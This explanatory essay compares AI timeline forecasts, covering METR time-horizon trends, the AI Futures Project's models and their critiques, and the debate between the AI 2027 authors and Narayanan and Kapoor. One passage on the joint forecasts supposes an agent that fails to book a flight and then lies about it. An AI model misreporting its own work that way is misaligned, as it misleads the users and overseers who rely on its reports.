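The three forecasters from 2023 are still in the same order. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) charts forecasts up to April 2026 and lists Kokotajlo first, Cotra eleventh and Erdil last of fifteen, apparently by date. Its definition is similar to theirs, though FutureSearch acknowledges having to stretch it for some people. Kokotajlo's date has moved both earlier and later, and the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives his median for a fully automated coder as mid-2028. In early 2025, when he still forecast AGI in 2027, the gap between his date and Erdil's had shrunk from 36 years to 28, but Erdil's expected wait had grown from ten times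 Kokotajlo's to about fifteen times.

FutureSearch also found that everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. Barnett had already asked Erdil about this pattern. If new evidence keeps shortening a forecast, the forecaster should expect that to continue and shorten it now. Erdil replied that he hadn't changed his mind often enough to conclude that he was biased.

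## Timeline models based on the length of tasks AI can do

Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasts are easier to analyze than most because, since 2025, they have been based partly on a published model. He, Eli Lifland and their colleagues at the AI Futures Project extend the trend in the length of tasks AI can complete, and estimate when those tasks will be long enough for AI to replace a company's programmers. Anyone can change one number in the model and see how far the forecast date moves.

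### How METR measures a time horizon

To measure how long tasks take humans, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a task's length is usually the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking the task. The professionals start each task with as little context as a new hire, so someone who already knew the project might finish a "two-hour" task much sooner.

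An AI agent then attempts every task six times, and a program scores the results. METR fits a logistic curve to them, which one can write as

P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b),

where P is the chance of success, t is the human time, h is the 50% time horizon and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which P is 80%. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, the 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes and the 80% horizon was 25 minutes, according to figures that the forum user tdo (2025) quotes in *tdko's Shortform*. Those two points put b at about 0.8, and the same curve implies that GPT-5 would reach 99% only on tasks of about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

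Forecasters can disagree because they define time horizons at different success levels. GPT-5's 50% and 80% horizons are 2.5 doublings apart. At one doubling every 4 months, two forecasters predicting when AI will reach "a one-year time horizon" could give dates 10 months apart because one means 50% success and the other means 80%.

### How fast the horizon has grown

In March 2025, METR estimated that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) repeated the estimate with a larger set of tasks and got a long-run doubling time of about 196 days, almost the same as with the old set. But for models since 2023, the estimated doubling time was 131 days with the new tasks, compared with 165 with the old ones. The new estimate is within the old one's range of 129 to 211 days, so the difference may be noise.

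The horizons of individual models suggest that growth has sped up. Understanding AI gives horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024 and 3 hours for GPT-5. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026.

| | Growth in horizon | Months between releases | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to o1 | 10 times | 21 | 6.3 months |
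| o1 to GPT-5 | 4.5 times | 8 | 3.7 months |
| GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 times | 6 | 3.0 months |

The last row is weak evidence, because the wide range for Opus 4.6 allows a doubling time from about 1.3 to 7 months. Cotra noted on Planned Obsolescence that only 19 of METR's tasks were longer than 8 hours, and that the model solved 14 of those at least once. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

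METR published a new chart in November 2026 that uses much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse at tasks that need judgement than at coding. A doubling time of four to four and a half months, close to METR's 131 days, is still a reasonable summary of the recent trend on coding tasks.

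The doubling time is also more certain than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. At 4 months per doubling, a factor of 2.3 corresponds to about 5 months of progress. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, a possible bias that remains untested.

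Progress also sped up on measures other than METR's tasks. Epoch AI looked at four measures of capability and found that progress on three accelerated around the time companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Progress on the fourth didn't accelerate, perhaps because models get only five attempts and no outside tools.

### The April 2025 model

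The AI Futures Project published its first model in April 2025 alongside AI 2027, a scenario of very fast AI progress. The model forecast when there would be a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply.

The model started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, the best at the time, and used a doubling time based on METR's recent data. In some runs the doubling time stayed constant, while in others each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. Each forecaster estimated how long a horizon a superhuman coder would need. The model also included the speedup from AI's own contribution to research.

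A horizon measured on test tasks might overstate what AI can do at work, so the forecasters tried a second method. They estimated when AI would reach its best possible score on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, then added time for each way real jobs are harder, such as larger codebases, slower feedback and several projects at once.

| Parameter | Kind of disagreement |
|---|---|
| Starting horizon | Rate |
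| Doubling time | Rate |
| Whether doublings speed up | Rate |
| Horizon that a superhuman coder needs | Threshold |
| Allowance for the gap between tests and real work | Threshold |
| What counts as a superhuman coder | Definition |

The starting horizon belongs with the rate of progress because it is a point on the path of capabilities. AI's contribution to research is also an assumption about the rate. The allowance for real work raises the test performance a forecaster requires, so it is part of the threshold.

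### titotal's critique

In June 2025 the blogger titotal published a long critique of this model. The main target was the accelerating curve. If the first doubling takes d months and each later one takes 10% less time, then n doublings take

10d × (1 − 0.9^n) months.

This never exceeds 10d, however large n is. If the first doubling takes 4 months, the horizon becomes infinite within 40 months, so even a forecaster who requires a thousand-year horizon would get a date within that time.

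titotal also objected that the curve made the starting point almost irrelevant. Going from GPT-5's 25 minutes to one working year, about 2,000 hours, takes 29 months on the curve above. If AI started with a horizon a million times shorter, which is less than two thousandths of a second, it would take 39 months. With a constant doubling time of 4 months, the same handicap would add 80 months. A forecast that barely changes when AI starts out a million times worse makes little use of what anyone has measured about AI.

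The third complaint was that the model's curves fitted METR's past data poorly, and that many other curves would fit it about as well but give very different forecasts.

Lifland accepted several of these points in a reply, and the group published a corrected model that gave later dates. By July 2025 his median for an AI that outperforms top human experts at everything was 2033, partly because of the corrections and a METR experiment in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down.

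He still defended the accelerating curve. People seem to need fewer new skills to go from one-year to two-year projects than from one-day to two-day tasks, so later doublings may be easier. And if AI ever matches people on projects of every length, its horizon has to become infinite at some point, which never happens if the doubling time stays constant. This is a good argument for some acceleration eventually, but it doesn't establish when the acceleration starts or why each doubling should be 10% faster.

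The first results after the critique supported titotal. A reader in tdo's thread pointed out that the group's chart showed an accelerating curve reaching an 80% horizon of 4 hours by the end of 2025, while GPT-5 was at 25 minutes in August. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the scenario's numerical measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. Growth in 2026 has been faster. The short doubling times in the table of models fit an accelerating curve, but so far they fit a single jump to a permanently faster pace about as well.

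Thomas Kwa of METR built a timeline model with only eight parameters to reduce the number of assumptions. It puts 99% automation of AI research and development at around 2032, according to METR's *Notes*.

### Changing one number at a time

The group replaced its model at the end of 2025. The new one forecasts when AI will reach the level of an "Automated Coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This definition doesn't specify how fast or cheap the AI has to be, so dates for the Automated Coder and the superhuman coder aren't directly comparable.

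In April 2026 the AI Futures Project lowered Kokotajlo's estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and his estimate of the 80% horizon needed for an Automated Coder from three years to one. The table applies these values to GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes and shows how many months after August 2025 the horizon would reach the required length.

| | Needs one working year | Needs three working years |
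|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 4 months | 48.9 | 55.3 |
| Doubling every 5.5 months | 67.3 | 76.0 |
| First doubling 4 months, each 10% faster than the last | 29.0 | 30.7 |
| First doubling 5.5 months, each 10% faster than the last | 39.8 | 42.2 |

If every doubling takes the same time, cutting only the threshold to a third brings the forecast date forward by 8.7 months, from 76.0 months away to 67.3. Shortening only the doubling time brings it forward by 20.7 months, to 55.3. The doubling time matters more because it affects all 14 doublings, while the lower threshold removes only 1.6 of them. If the doublings speed up, the lower threshold brings the date forward by only 2.3 months, and the shorter first doubling time by 11.5.

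The assumption about whether doublings speed up affects the forecast date most, and it is also the one that past data do least to settle. Keeping Kokotajlo's old estimates but letting the doublings speed up makes the date 33.8 months earlier, moving it from the end of 2031 to early 2029. His two revisions together move the date by less than that if the doubling time stays constant.

The real model is more complicated because it makes the horizon depend on effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) and includes AI's help with research. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved about a year and a half earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. That is between the 13-month shift his revisions produce on the accelerating curve and the 27-month shift they produce with constant doublings.

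Lifland's median moved from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026). He cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4.5 but announced no change in the horizon he required. A faster rate and new data were therefore enough to move his forecast at least as far as Kokotajlo's moved.

Before April, both men used the same 5.5-month doubling time but gave dates more than two years apart, so today's rate can't explain the gap. Some of it may come from judgement outside the model. In January 2026, Lifland added about a year and a half to the model's date for the Automated Coder to allow for things the model left out, an adjustment about as large as the whole spring revision.

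Kokotajlo lowered the threshold because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. The same model also changed his estimate of the rate of progress, which makes rate and threshold harder to separate. It did better than he expected on METR's tasks, which suggested faster progress, and it was more useful than he expected for a model with its time horizon, which suggested that a shorter horizon would be enough.

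### From task length to speedups

By August 2026 the group had doubts about using time horizons to set the threshold. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged that it was unclear what horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. They also noted that people disagree strongly about how much the trend should accelerate.

They now prefer to extrapolate "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. The model tracks uplift minus one, so that no help counts as zero, and projects how this number will keep doubling until uplift reaches the level of an Automated Coder. For example, using invented figures, if AI now makes engineers 1.5 times as fast and an Automated Coder would make them 9 times as fast, uplift minus one has to grow from 0.5 to 8, which is four doublings. They also tried a method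 based on revenue. The dates came out slightly earlier than before.

Uplift is closer than a test score to the event being forecast, but forecasters still have to decide how much uplift is enough, and it is hard to measure. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that its experiments on programmers are no longer reliable, because some developers refuse to take part or hold back the tasks on which AI would help them most. Indirect estimates need more assumptions. For example, Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as before AI, and Kwa used standard economic assumptions to infer from this that coding agents had more than doubled their productivity.

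The forecast dates moved again in November 2026, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times) and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that this put AI's contribution five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expects the fastest progress, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

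This revision is about the rate of progress, but the forecast event has also changed again. A superhuman AI researcher exists roughly when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. That is harder to achieve than automating coding, so going from "Automated Coder in mid-2028" to "superhuman AI researcher in 2027" is a bigger change than the difference between the dates. Outsiders also can't check much of the evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, and much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

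### Clean tasks and messy work

Unlike most jobs, most of METR's tasks are self-contained, come with clear instructions and have an answer that a program can score. METR found that AI did worse on its messier tasks, and much worse when the scoring considered the quality of the whole result rather than whether it passed automatic tests. In another METR study, the people who maintain software projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark.

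The open-ended tasks in the November 2026 update gave similar results. Models had to design new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks resemble the parts of AI research that a superhuman coder wouldn't have to do but a superhuman AI researcher would.

How much this delays a forecast depends on whether AI improves at messy work as fast as it does at the measured tasks. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, though the horizons differed, and it expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. If the horizon on messy work is always one-hundredth of the measured one, AI needs 6.6 more doublings to reach a given horizon there, which would take 27 months at 4 months each. Forecasters can accept METR's trend and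 still require a longer horizon on its tasks, so this is a disagreement about thresholds.

But the gap may not stay constant. Companies train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best when a program can check the answer quickly. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where nobody may know for months whether the choice was good. If messy abilities improve more slowly for this reason, the gap grows over time and the disagreement is about the rate of progress. A forecaster who adds a fixed delay would then predict a date that is too early.

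There is also an argument for a lower threshold. Cotra points out on Planned Obsolescence that a one-hour debugging task is hard to divide among several people, but a month-long project usually isn't, and a project that takes years nearly always consists of smaller pieces. If so, AI that reliably completes 80-hour tasks might manage projects of any size, with some agents assigning the pieces and others doing them. She doubts this will fully work, because dividing up a six-month project well could itself be a two-month task.

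An 80-hour threshold is 1/25 of Kokotajlo's threshold of one working year. Using the lower threshold removes 4.6 doublings, or about 19 months at the 4-month rate. That offsets most of the time that a hundredfold allowance for messy work would add. We can't tell from METR's present tasks which correction is closer to the truth. A better test would be to give agents whole projects inside a company and record how often an experienced colleague accepts the result.

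### The 2026 acceleration in pretraining loss

The strongest recent sign of a faster rate comes from pretraining loss rather than task lengths. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. Loss, or log-perplexity, measures how well the model predicts text it hasn't seen, and lower is better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's loss figures for models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same code from the company's codebase.

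Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed these figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR has since given a range of four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

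In a timeline model, AI's improvement at predicting code bears on the doubling time and on whether doublings speed up. It doesn't affect the required horizon, the allowance for messy work, or the definition of an Automated Coder. If someone thinks AI needs a three-year horizon to replace programmers, better code prediction is no reason to lower that requirement to one year.

The figures shouldn't go straight into the model, even for the rate. Loss was a poor guide to task length before 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although horizons grew from minutes to hours. Much of that growth came from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining and, as Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, doesn't affect this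 measure. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives their scores on a capability index as 127 and 149.

A sevenfold faster fall in loss therefore doesn't imply a sevenfold shorter doubling time. Two broad capability indexes, from Epoch AI and METR, show no matching break in trend in 2026. METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use the text they generate while working on a problem, so scores can improve when loss doesn't, and vice versa. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, partly because its loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat.

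The break could also be a one-off. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum user gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and got two years of ordinary research gains at once. If so, the steep fall should end when OpenAI has used up the backlog, and a forecaster who shortened the doubling time to match would have to lengthen it again.

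## AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology

Kokotajlo and Lifland have also tried to identify exactly where they differ from their best-known opponents, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton who expect AI to spread about as gradually as electricity did. In November 2025, the four published a joint essay with Thomas Larsen, a colleague of Kokotajlo and Lifland at the AI Futures Project. The researcher Nicholas Carlini brought the group together and wrote the first draft. The two sides agree about most of the next few years but disagree sharply about what comes after.

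### Two forecasts from April 2025

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, happened to come out two weeks after the AI 2027 scenario. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades. A new AI method changes little until someone builds a product with it, people and firms decide to use the product, and organisations and laws adapt. Each of these stages has its own limit on how fast it can happen.

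The early stages can't get far ahead of the later ones, because they need feedback from real use. In Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, Steve Newman compares Waymo's self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that plays chess. After about 20 years of development, the cars still weren't available on freeways or in snow. AlphaZero needed three hours of training to play better than any human. It could practise against itself as fast as its computers allowed, but Waymo had to test each improvement on real roads.

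Kokotajlo's group at the AI Futures Project replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. They expect AI to start improving itself within 2 to 10 years, and they think the resulting models will be so capable that most arguments about what AI can't do will stop mattering. Waymo's AI was slow to learn to drive because it needed far more data than teenagers, who learn in a few months and in some cases are passable after 10 or 20 hours at the wheel. The group sees no reason why future AI should need as much data as Waymo's did, or even as much as a person.

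One apparent disagreement was only about wording. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that AI would take over AI research gradually, with no single moment when self-improvement begins. Kokotajlo's group agreed, and their model also has no sudden jumps, though growth in it becomes very steep.

Each side regards the other's main question as secondary. Slow adoption of AI by hospitals matters little to Kokotajlo's group, because the most important adopters in their scenario are the AI companies themselves, followed by the government and the military. The companies already use their newest models for research. Narayanan and Kapoor barely mentioned self-improvement in their essay. In September 2025, they explained in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that the main obstacles to powerful AI are outside the AI, so a system that improves its own design doesn't remove them. But they conceded in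 a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if self-improvement is achieved, so their view also depends at least partly on that question.

### Disagreements about the present

The two sides disagree even about how fast people are adopting AI now. Kokotajlo's group cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. They add that many of the doctors who "use AI" use it to transcribe dictated notes.

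Another study found that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but that it was used in only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the second figure more informative. Kokotajlo's group answers that time is a poor measure of importance, since the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon.

The two sides disagree about what counts as AI adoption, even when describing adoption that has already happened. More surveys won't resolve this unless both sides first agree on a definition. They also disagree about whose adoption matters. Narayanan and Kapoor look at high-stakes uses such as predicting sepsis or criminal reoffending, where institutions mostly rely on statistical methods that are decades old. Kokotajlo's group thinks the most aggressive adopters will set the pace.

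### What the authors meant by "strong AGI"

Asterisk's joint essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, begins by defining "strong AGI", because the authors had found that people meant different things by the term. They settled on something like "humans in the cloud", meaning systems that learn, adapt, handle new situations, work on their own and coordinate with each other at least as well as top humans. These systems can do virtually everything people can, but faster and more cheaply.

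This definition allowed the authors to make two conditional forecasts. The first is that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists. When it automates one task, people will move to another, and when it automates part of AI research, another part will hold up progress. Kokotajlo's group adds that AI might stop being normal somewhat before the first strong AGI. The second forecast is that if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within the next decade, the results won't be normal at all.

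The second forecast is a smaller concession than it looks, because its conclusion almost follows from the definition of strong AGI. A system that adapts at least as well as top humans can also take over whatever new tasks people move to. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that their framework would already have failed if strong AGI arrived within a decade. They leave open whether strong AGI could still be normal if it developed much more slowly.

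The AI 2027 authors gave their median dates for strong AGI, which had moved later in the seven months since the scenario appeared.

| | Median in April 2025 | Median in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2028 | 2030 |
| Larsen | 2031 | 2033 |
| Lifland | 2031 | 2035 |

They attributed the change to events since April and to improvements in their model. Their scenario, in which strong AGI arrives in 2027, was always somewhat faster than their median forecasts.

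Narayanan and Kapoor gave no date for strong AGI, but they expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. Strong AGI can do virtually everything people can, so their forecast seems to put it after 2075, at least 40 years later than Lifland's median.

### A search for near-term disagreements

The essay grew out of a July 2025 workshop that Larsen, Kapoor and Carlini attended. They had expected such different views of the long term to imply different predictions for the next few years, but after two days of looking they had found no strongly held disagreements about the near future.

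In the essay, all the authors thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 a single AI system would match or beat expert humans on every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. They also agreed that AI might still be unreliable at simple tasks. None would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. They meant that it might sometimes get distracted by the website, fail to book anything and then lie about it, not that it might choose an inconvenient departure time.

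They expected that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. They also expected that in early 2029 people would still do most jobs and AI would not be able to discover new science independently.

This agreement is weaker than it sounds, because people with very different probabilities can all call something "possible" or "probably not". Someone with a median of 2030 might give strong AGI a 35% chance of arriving before 2029, while someone who expects it after 2075 might give it 1%. Both could agree with the statement about 2029, and the AI 2027 team said they agreed with it "only barely". The failed search therefore shows that the two sides expected similar events, though they may still have assigned them very different probabilities. Asking everyone for their probabilities might have revealed the disagreement they were looking for.

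### AGI as a property of a system and its environment

Agreeing on a definition of strong AGI didn't settle whether it is a property of the AI system alone. Narayanan and Kapoor think any form of AGI is a joint property of a system and its environment. For example, a model might be able to run the accounts of a firm with digital records and clear procedures, but not those of a firm where half the procedures are unwritten and known to only one employee. If they are right, nobody can tell whether a model is AGI by examining the model alone.

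"AI as Normal Technology" concludes that companies can't build strong AGI in a laboratory by making language models larger, because such a system has to learn from being used in the world. In the rate-and-threshold model used so far, capability C then depends on the effects that AI has already had. "AI 2027" also predicts a feedback loop, but inside the laboratory, where better AI produces better AI research. The disagreement about what AGI means is therefore partly a disagreement about how fast C can grow.

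In a July 2026 keynote at a machine-learning conference, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) agreed with people who think AGI is already here, provided that they mean AI capable of a range of economically valuable tasks. He argued that today's models could transform the economy with no further improvement, as people gradually remove the obstacles to using them over a couple of decades. Narayanan, one of the best-known sceptics of fast timelines, would therefore date AGI either to the present or to some time after 2075, depending on the definition.

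### From benchmarks to jobs

All the authors agree that good benchmark scores overstate how useful AI is at work, but they disagree about how much. Narayanan and Kapoor think an AI could be superhuman at fixing the software bugs in SWE-bench and still be unable to replace software engineers. Kokotajlo's group considers some benchmarks, such as RE-Bench and METR's software tasks, important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research. This is a threshold disagreement, since both sides can agree on a score but disagree about what AI can do outside the test.

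One reason for the gap is reliability. Suppose an agent scores 70% on a benchmark. It might succeed every time at 70% of the tasks, and a company could then give it only those. Or it might fail at random 30% of the time on every task. It would then get five attempts in a row right only 17% of the time, and someone would have to check everything. Narayanan reports that none of the agent benchmarks his team examined distinguished between these cases. The team measured reliability separately and found that it had risen by only 5 or 10 percentage points across about two years of models, while accuracy had risen sharply.

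Another reason is that benchmarks cover only part of a job. Narayanan divides software engineering into deciding what to build, writing and debugging the code, and delivering a product that someone can be held accountable for. Writing and debugging took up perhaps a third of the work before AI. If AI did all of it instantly and the rest took as long as before, engineers would work only 1.5 times as fast.

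Kokotajlo's group thinks AI's unreliability will plausibly be gone within 5 years and probably within 10, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to take much longer. This part of the dispute is about the rate of progress and should be testable by about 2035.

### Four models of automated AI research

The largest remaining disagreement about the rate of progress is over what happens as AI does more AI research. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) organised the July 2025 workshop to discuss this question with people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes participants repeatedly talking past each other because they had different models of automation in mind.

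| Model | What happens as AI improves | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | AI does a growing share of research, and faster progress soon removes each bottleneck | Research becomes 10, then 100, then 1,000 times as productive |
| Fizzle | AI does a growing share of research, but the research yields too little to sustain the acceleration | Capabilities level off fairly early |
| Amdahl's law | AI automates some research tasks but can't do others | The remaining human work limits the pace |
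| Expanding pie | Progress keeps requiring new kinds of human work | Progress may be very fast, but people stay central |

Amdahl's law is a rule from computer science about speeding up one part of a process. In its simplest form, if AI does a share p of the work in no time and people do the rest at their usual pace, research speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − p).

| Share of the work that AI does | Speed of research |
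|---|---|
| 12% | 1.1 times as fast |
| 44% | 1.8 times as fast |
| 90% | 10 times as fast |
| 99% | 100 times as fast |

Most of the acceleration comes at the end. Automating the first 44% of the work less than doubles the speed of research, while going from 90% to 99% multiplies it by ten. A company at 44% could be at the start of an explosion, if AI eventually does 99% of the work, or could never get research beyond 2.5 times its original speed, if AI gets stuck at 60%.

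METR's estimate for Anthropic is close to that point. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the acceleration, AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast. Taken literally, that corresponds to a share of 44%. That acceleration is larger than many sceptics expected, but it is consistent with all four models.

### Why the same data fit both views

Toner and colleagues conclude that new data may not resolve the dispute, because each side can explain away results that seem to contradict its view. If AI struggles to operate a mouse and keyboard, someone who expects slow progress takes this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone who expects fast progress blames poor software tools and expects AI to catch up once they improve. If AI automates a growing share of research tasks, those who expect fast progress think this will speed up the automation of the rest. Those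 who expect slow progress think the automated tasks were unusually easy to describe and check, so rapid progress only means that AI reaches the next obstacle sooner.

One participant, who worked at an AI company, had used the company's internal AI tools to make about a thousand practice environments for training future models. This could be an early case of AI building its successor, or it could be an engineer using a good tool.

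Measuring the share of research that AI does would also not be enough to tell the models apart. In the expanding-pie model, AI might do 95% of what researchers did in 2025, but by then researchers would spend most of their time on work that didn't exist in 2025. In the fizzle model, the share keeps rising while capabilities level off. Telling the models apart would require tracking the share of current work, the amount of research and the resulting progress together.

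*AI 2027* is easier to test than "AI as Normal Technology". Kokotajlo's group gives dates, so its forecast could prove wrong within a few years. Narayanan and Kapoor describe their thesis as "almost tautological" to many readers, and they argue that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of it. This is consistent with their argument, which is mostly about what happens after AI leaves the laboratory, but it makes the thesis hard to test with data about AI's abilities.

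"AI as Normal Technology" makes some riskier predictions. One is that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the humans work in teams with simple tools. Another is that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. Anyone could test the first prediction with a forecasting tournament.

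It is also hard to compare the two sides by changing one assumption at a time. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that combining parts of their worldview with parts of AI 2027 risks producing an inconsistent mixture. If they are right, a forecast that uses one side's rate of progress and the other's capability threshold describes a view nobody could sensibly hold, and the 40-year gap can't be meaningfully divided into a share due to rates and a share due to thresholds.

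### Google DeepMind's two statements

Two statements from Google DeepMind show how hard it is to choose between AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology. In October 2026 the company reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), its internal index of capabilities had risen steadily, and about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

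In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI that helps build its successors was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026).

At first sight the October report favours Narayanan and Kapoor. AI wrote most of the code and progress didn't accelerate, which is what one would expect if writing code was never the bottleneck. But the explosion model also starts slowly, with an early boost of perhaps 20%. If AI handled the other 12% of code changes instantly and gave no help with the rest, work would be about 1.1 times as fast, and an index of capabilities could easily miss a difference that small. (Code changes are also only part of research, and AI surely saved some time on changes that needed a human.)

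The November remark is weaker evidence, although it seems to favour Kokotajlo's group, because Kavukcuoglu gave no figure and "major factor" could describe anything from a modest saving of time to a doubling of the pace. AI may have become more useful within two months, or the two statements may describe the same situation differently. For instance, AI that generates training data helps to build its successor without necessarily speeding up progress. Toner and colleagues list researchers' impressions among the most valuable indicators that are easy to collect, but they warn that these can mislead and that companies have reasons to share information selectively.

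DeepMind's statements would be more useful for testing the explosion model against Amdahl's law if the company estimated the speedup from AI by the same method every few months. The explosion model predicts that the estimate will keep rising as AI does more of the work, while Amdahl's law predicts that it will level off. The joint essay supports more openness of this kind because both sides agree that very fast progress in secret would be dangerous, whether or not it is likely.

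### The joint forecasts after a year

A year after the essay, one of its shared forecasts has failed and another looks likely to come true early.

| Forecast from November 2025 | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI may beat experts on all current benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, possibly even on ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with software that preserves its reasoning, but 62.7% with the standard software |
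| AI may still fail at simple everyday tasks at the end of 2029 | Undecided |
| Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029 | Undecided, but the AI 2027 authors now expect faster progress |
| People will still do most jobs in early 2029 | Undecided, though true so far |
| AI will not be able to discover new science independently by early 2029 | Already wrong for mathematics |

The last forecast failed within about six months. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, the mathematician Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026). The authors had expected AI to be incapable of such discoveries for almost three more years.

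*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists other results from AI, including a proof that solutions to a forced version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time. AI has also proposed a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum speedups, in a form that a computer can check, and produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November, but a mathematician guided it, so it is a less clear case of independent discovery.

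The authors underestimated the rate of progress. They didn't define "new science" or "independently", so one could still defend the forecast by arguing that mathematics isn't science because nobody has to run an experiment. But it is hard to believe that in 2025 they would have called a disproof of the unit distance conjecture unsurprising.

But both sides made the same mistake, so the result doesn't show which of them has the better theory. It is somewhat more awkward for Narayanan, who argued in his July keynote that AI is much better at tasks whose results are easy to verify, and that creativity is the clearest example of a task where they are hard to verify. He allowed for exceptions in narrow areas such as Erdős's problems, but thought language models were nowhere near making the great scientific discoveries that connect seemingly unrelated fields.

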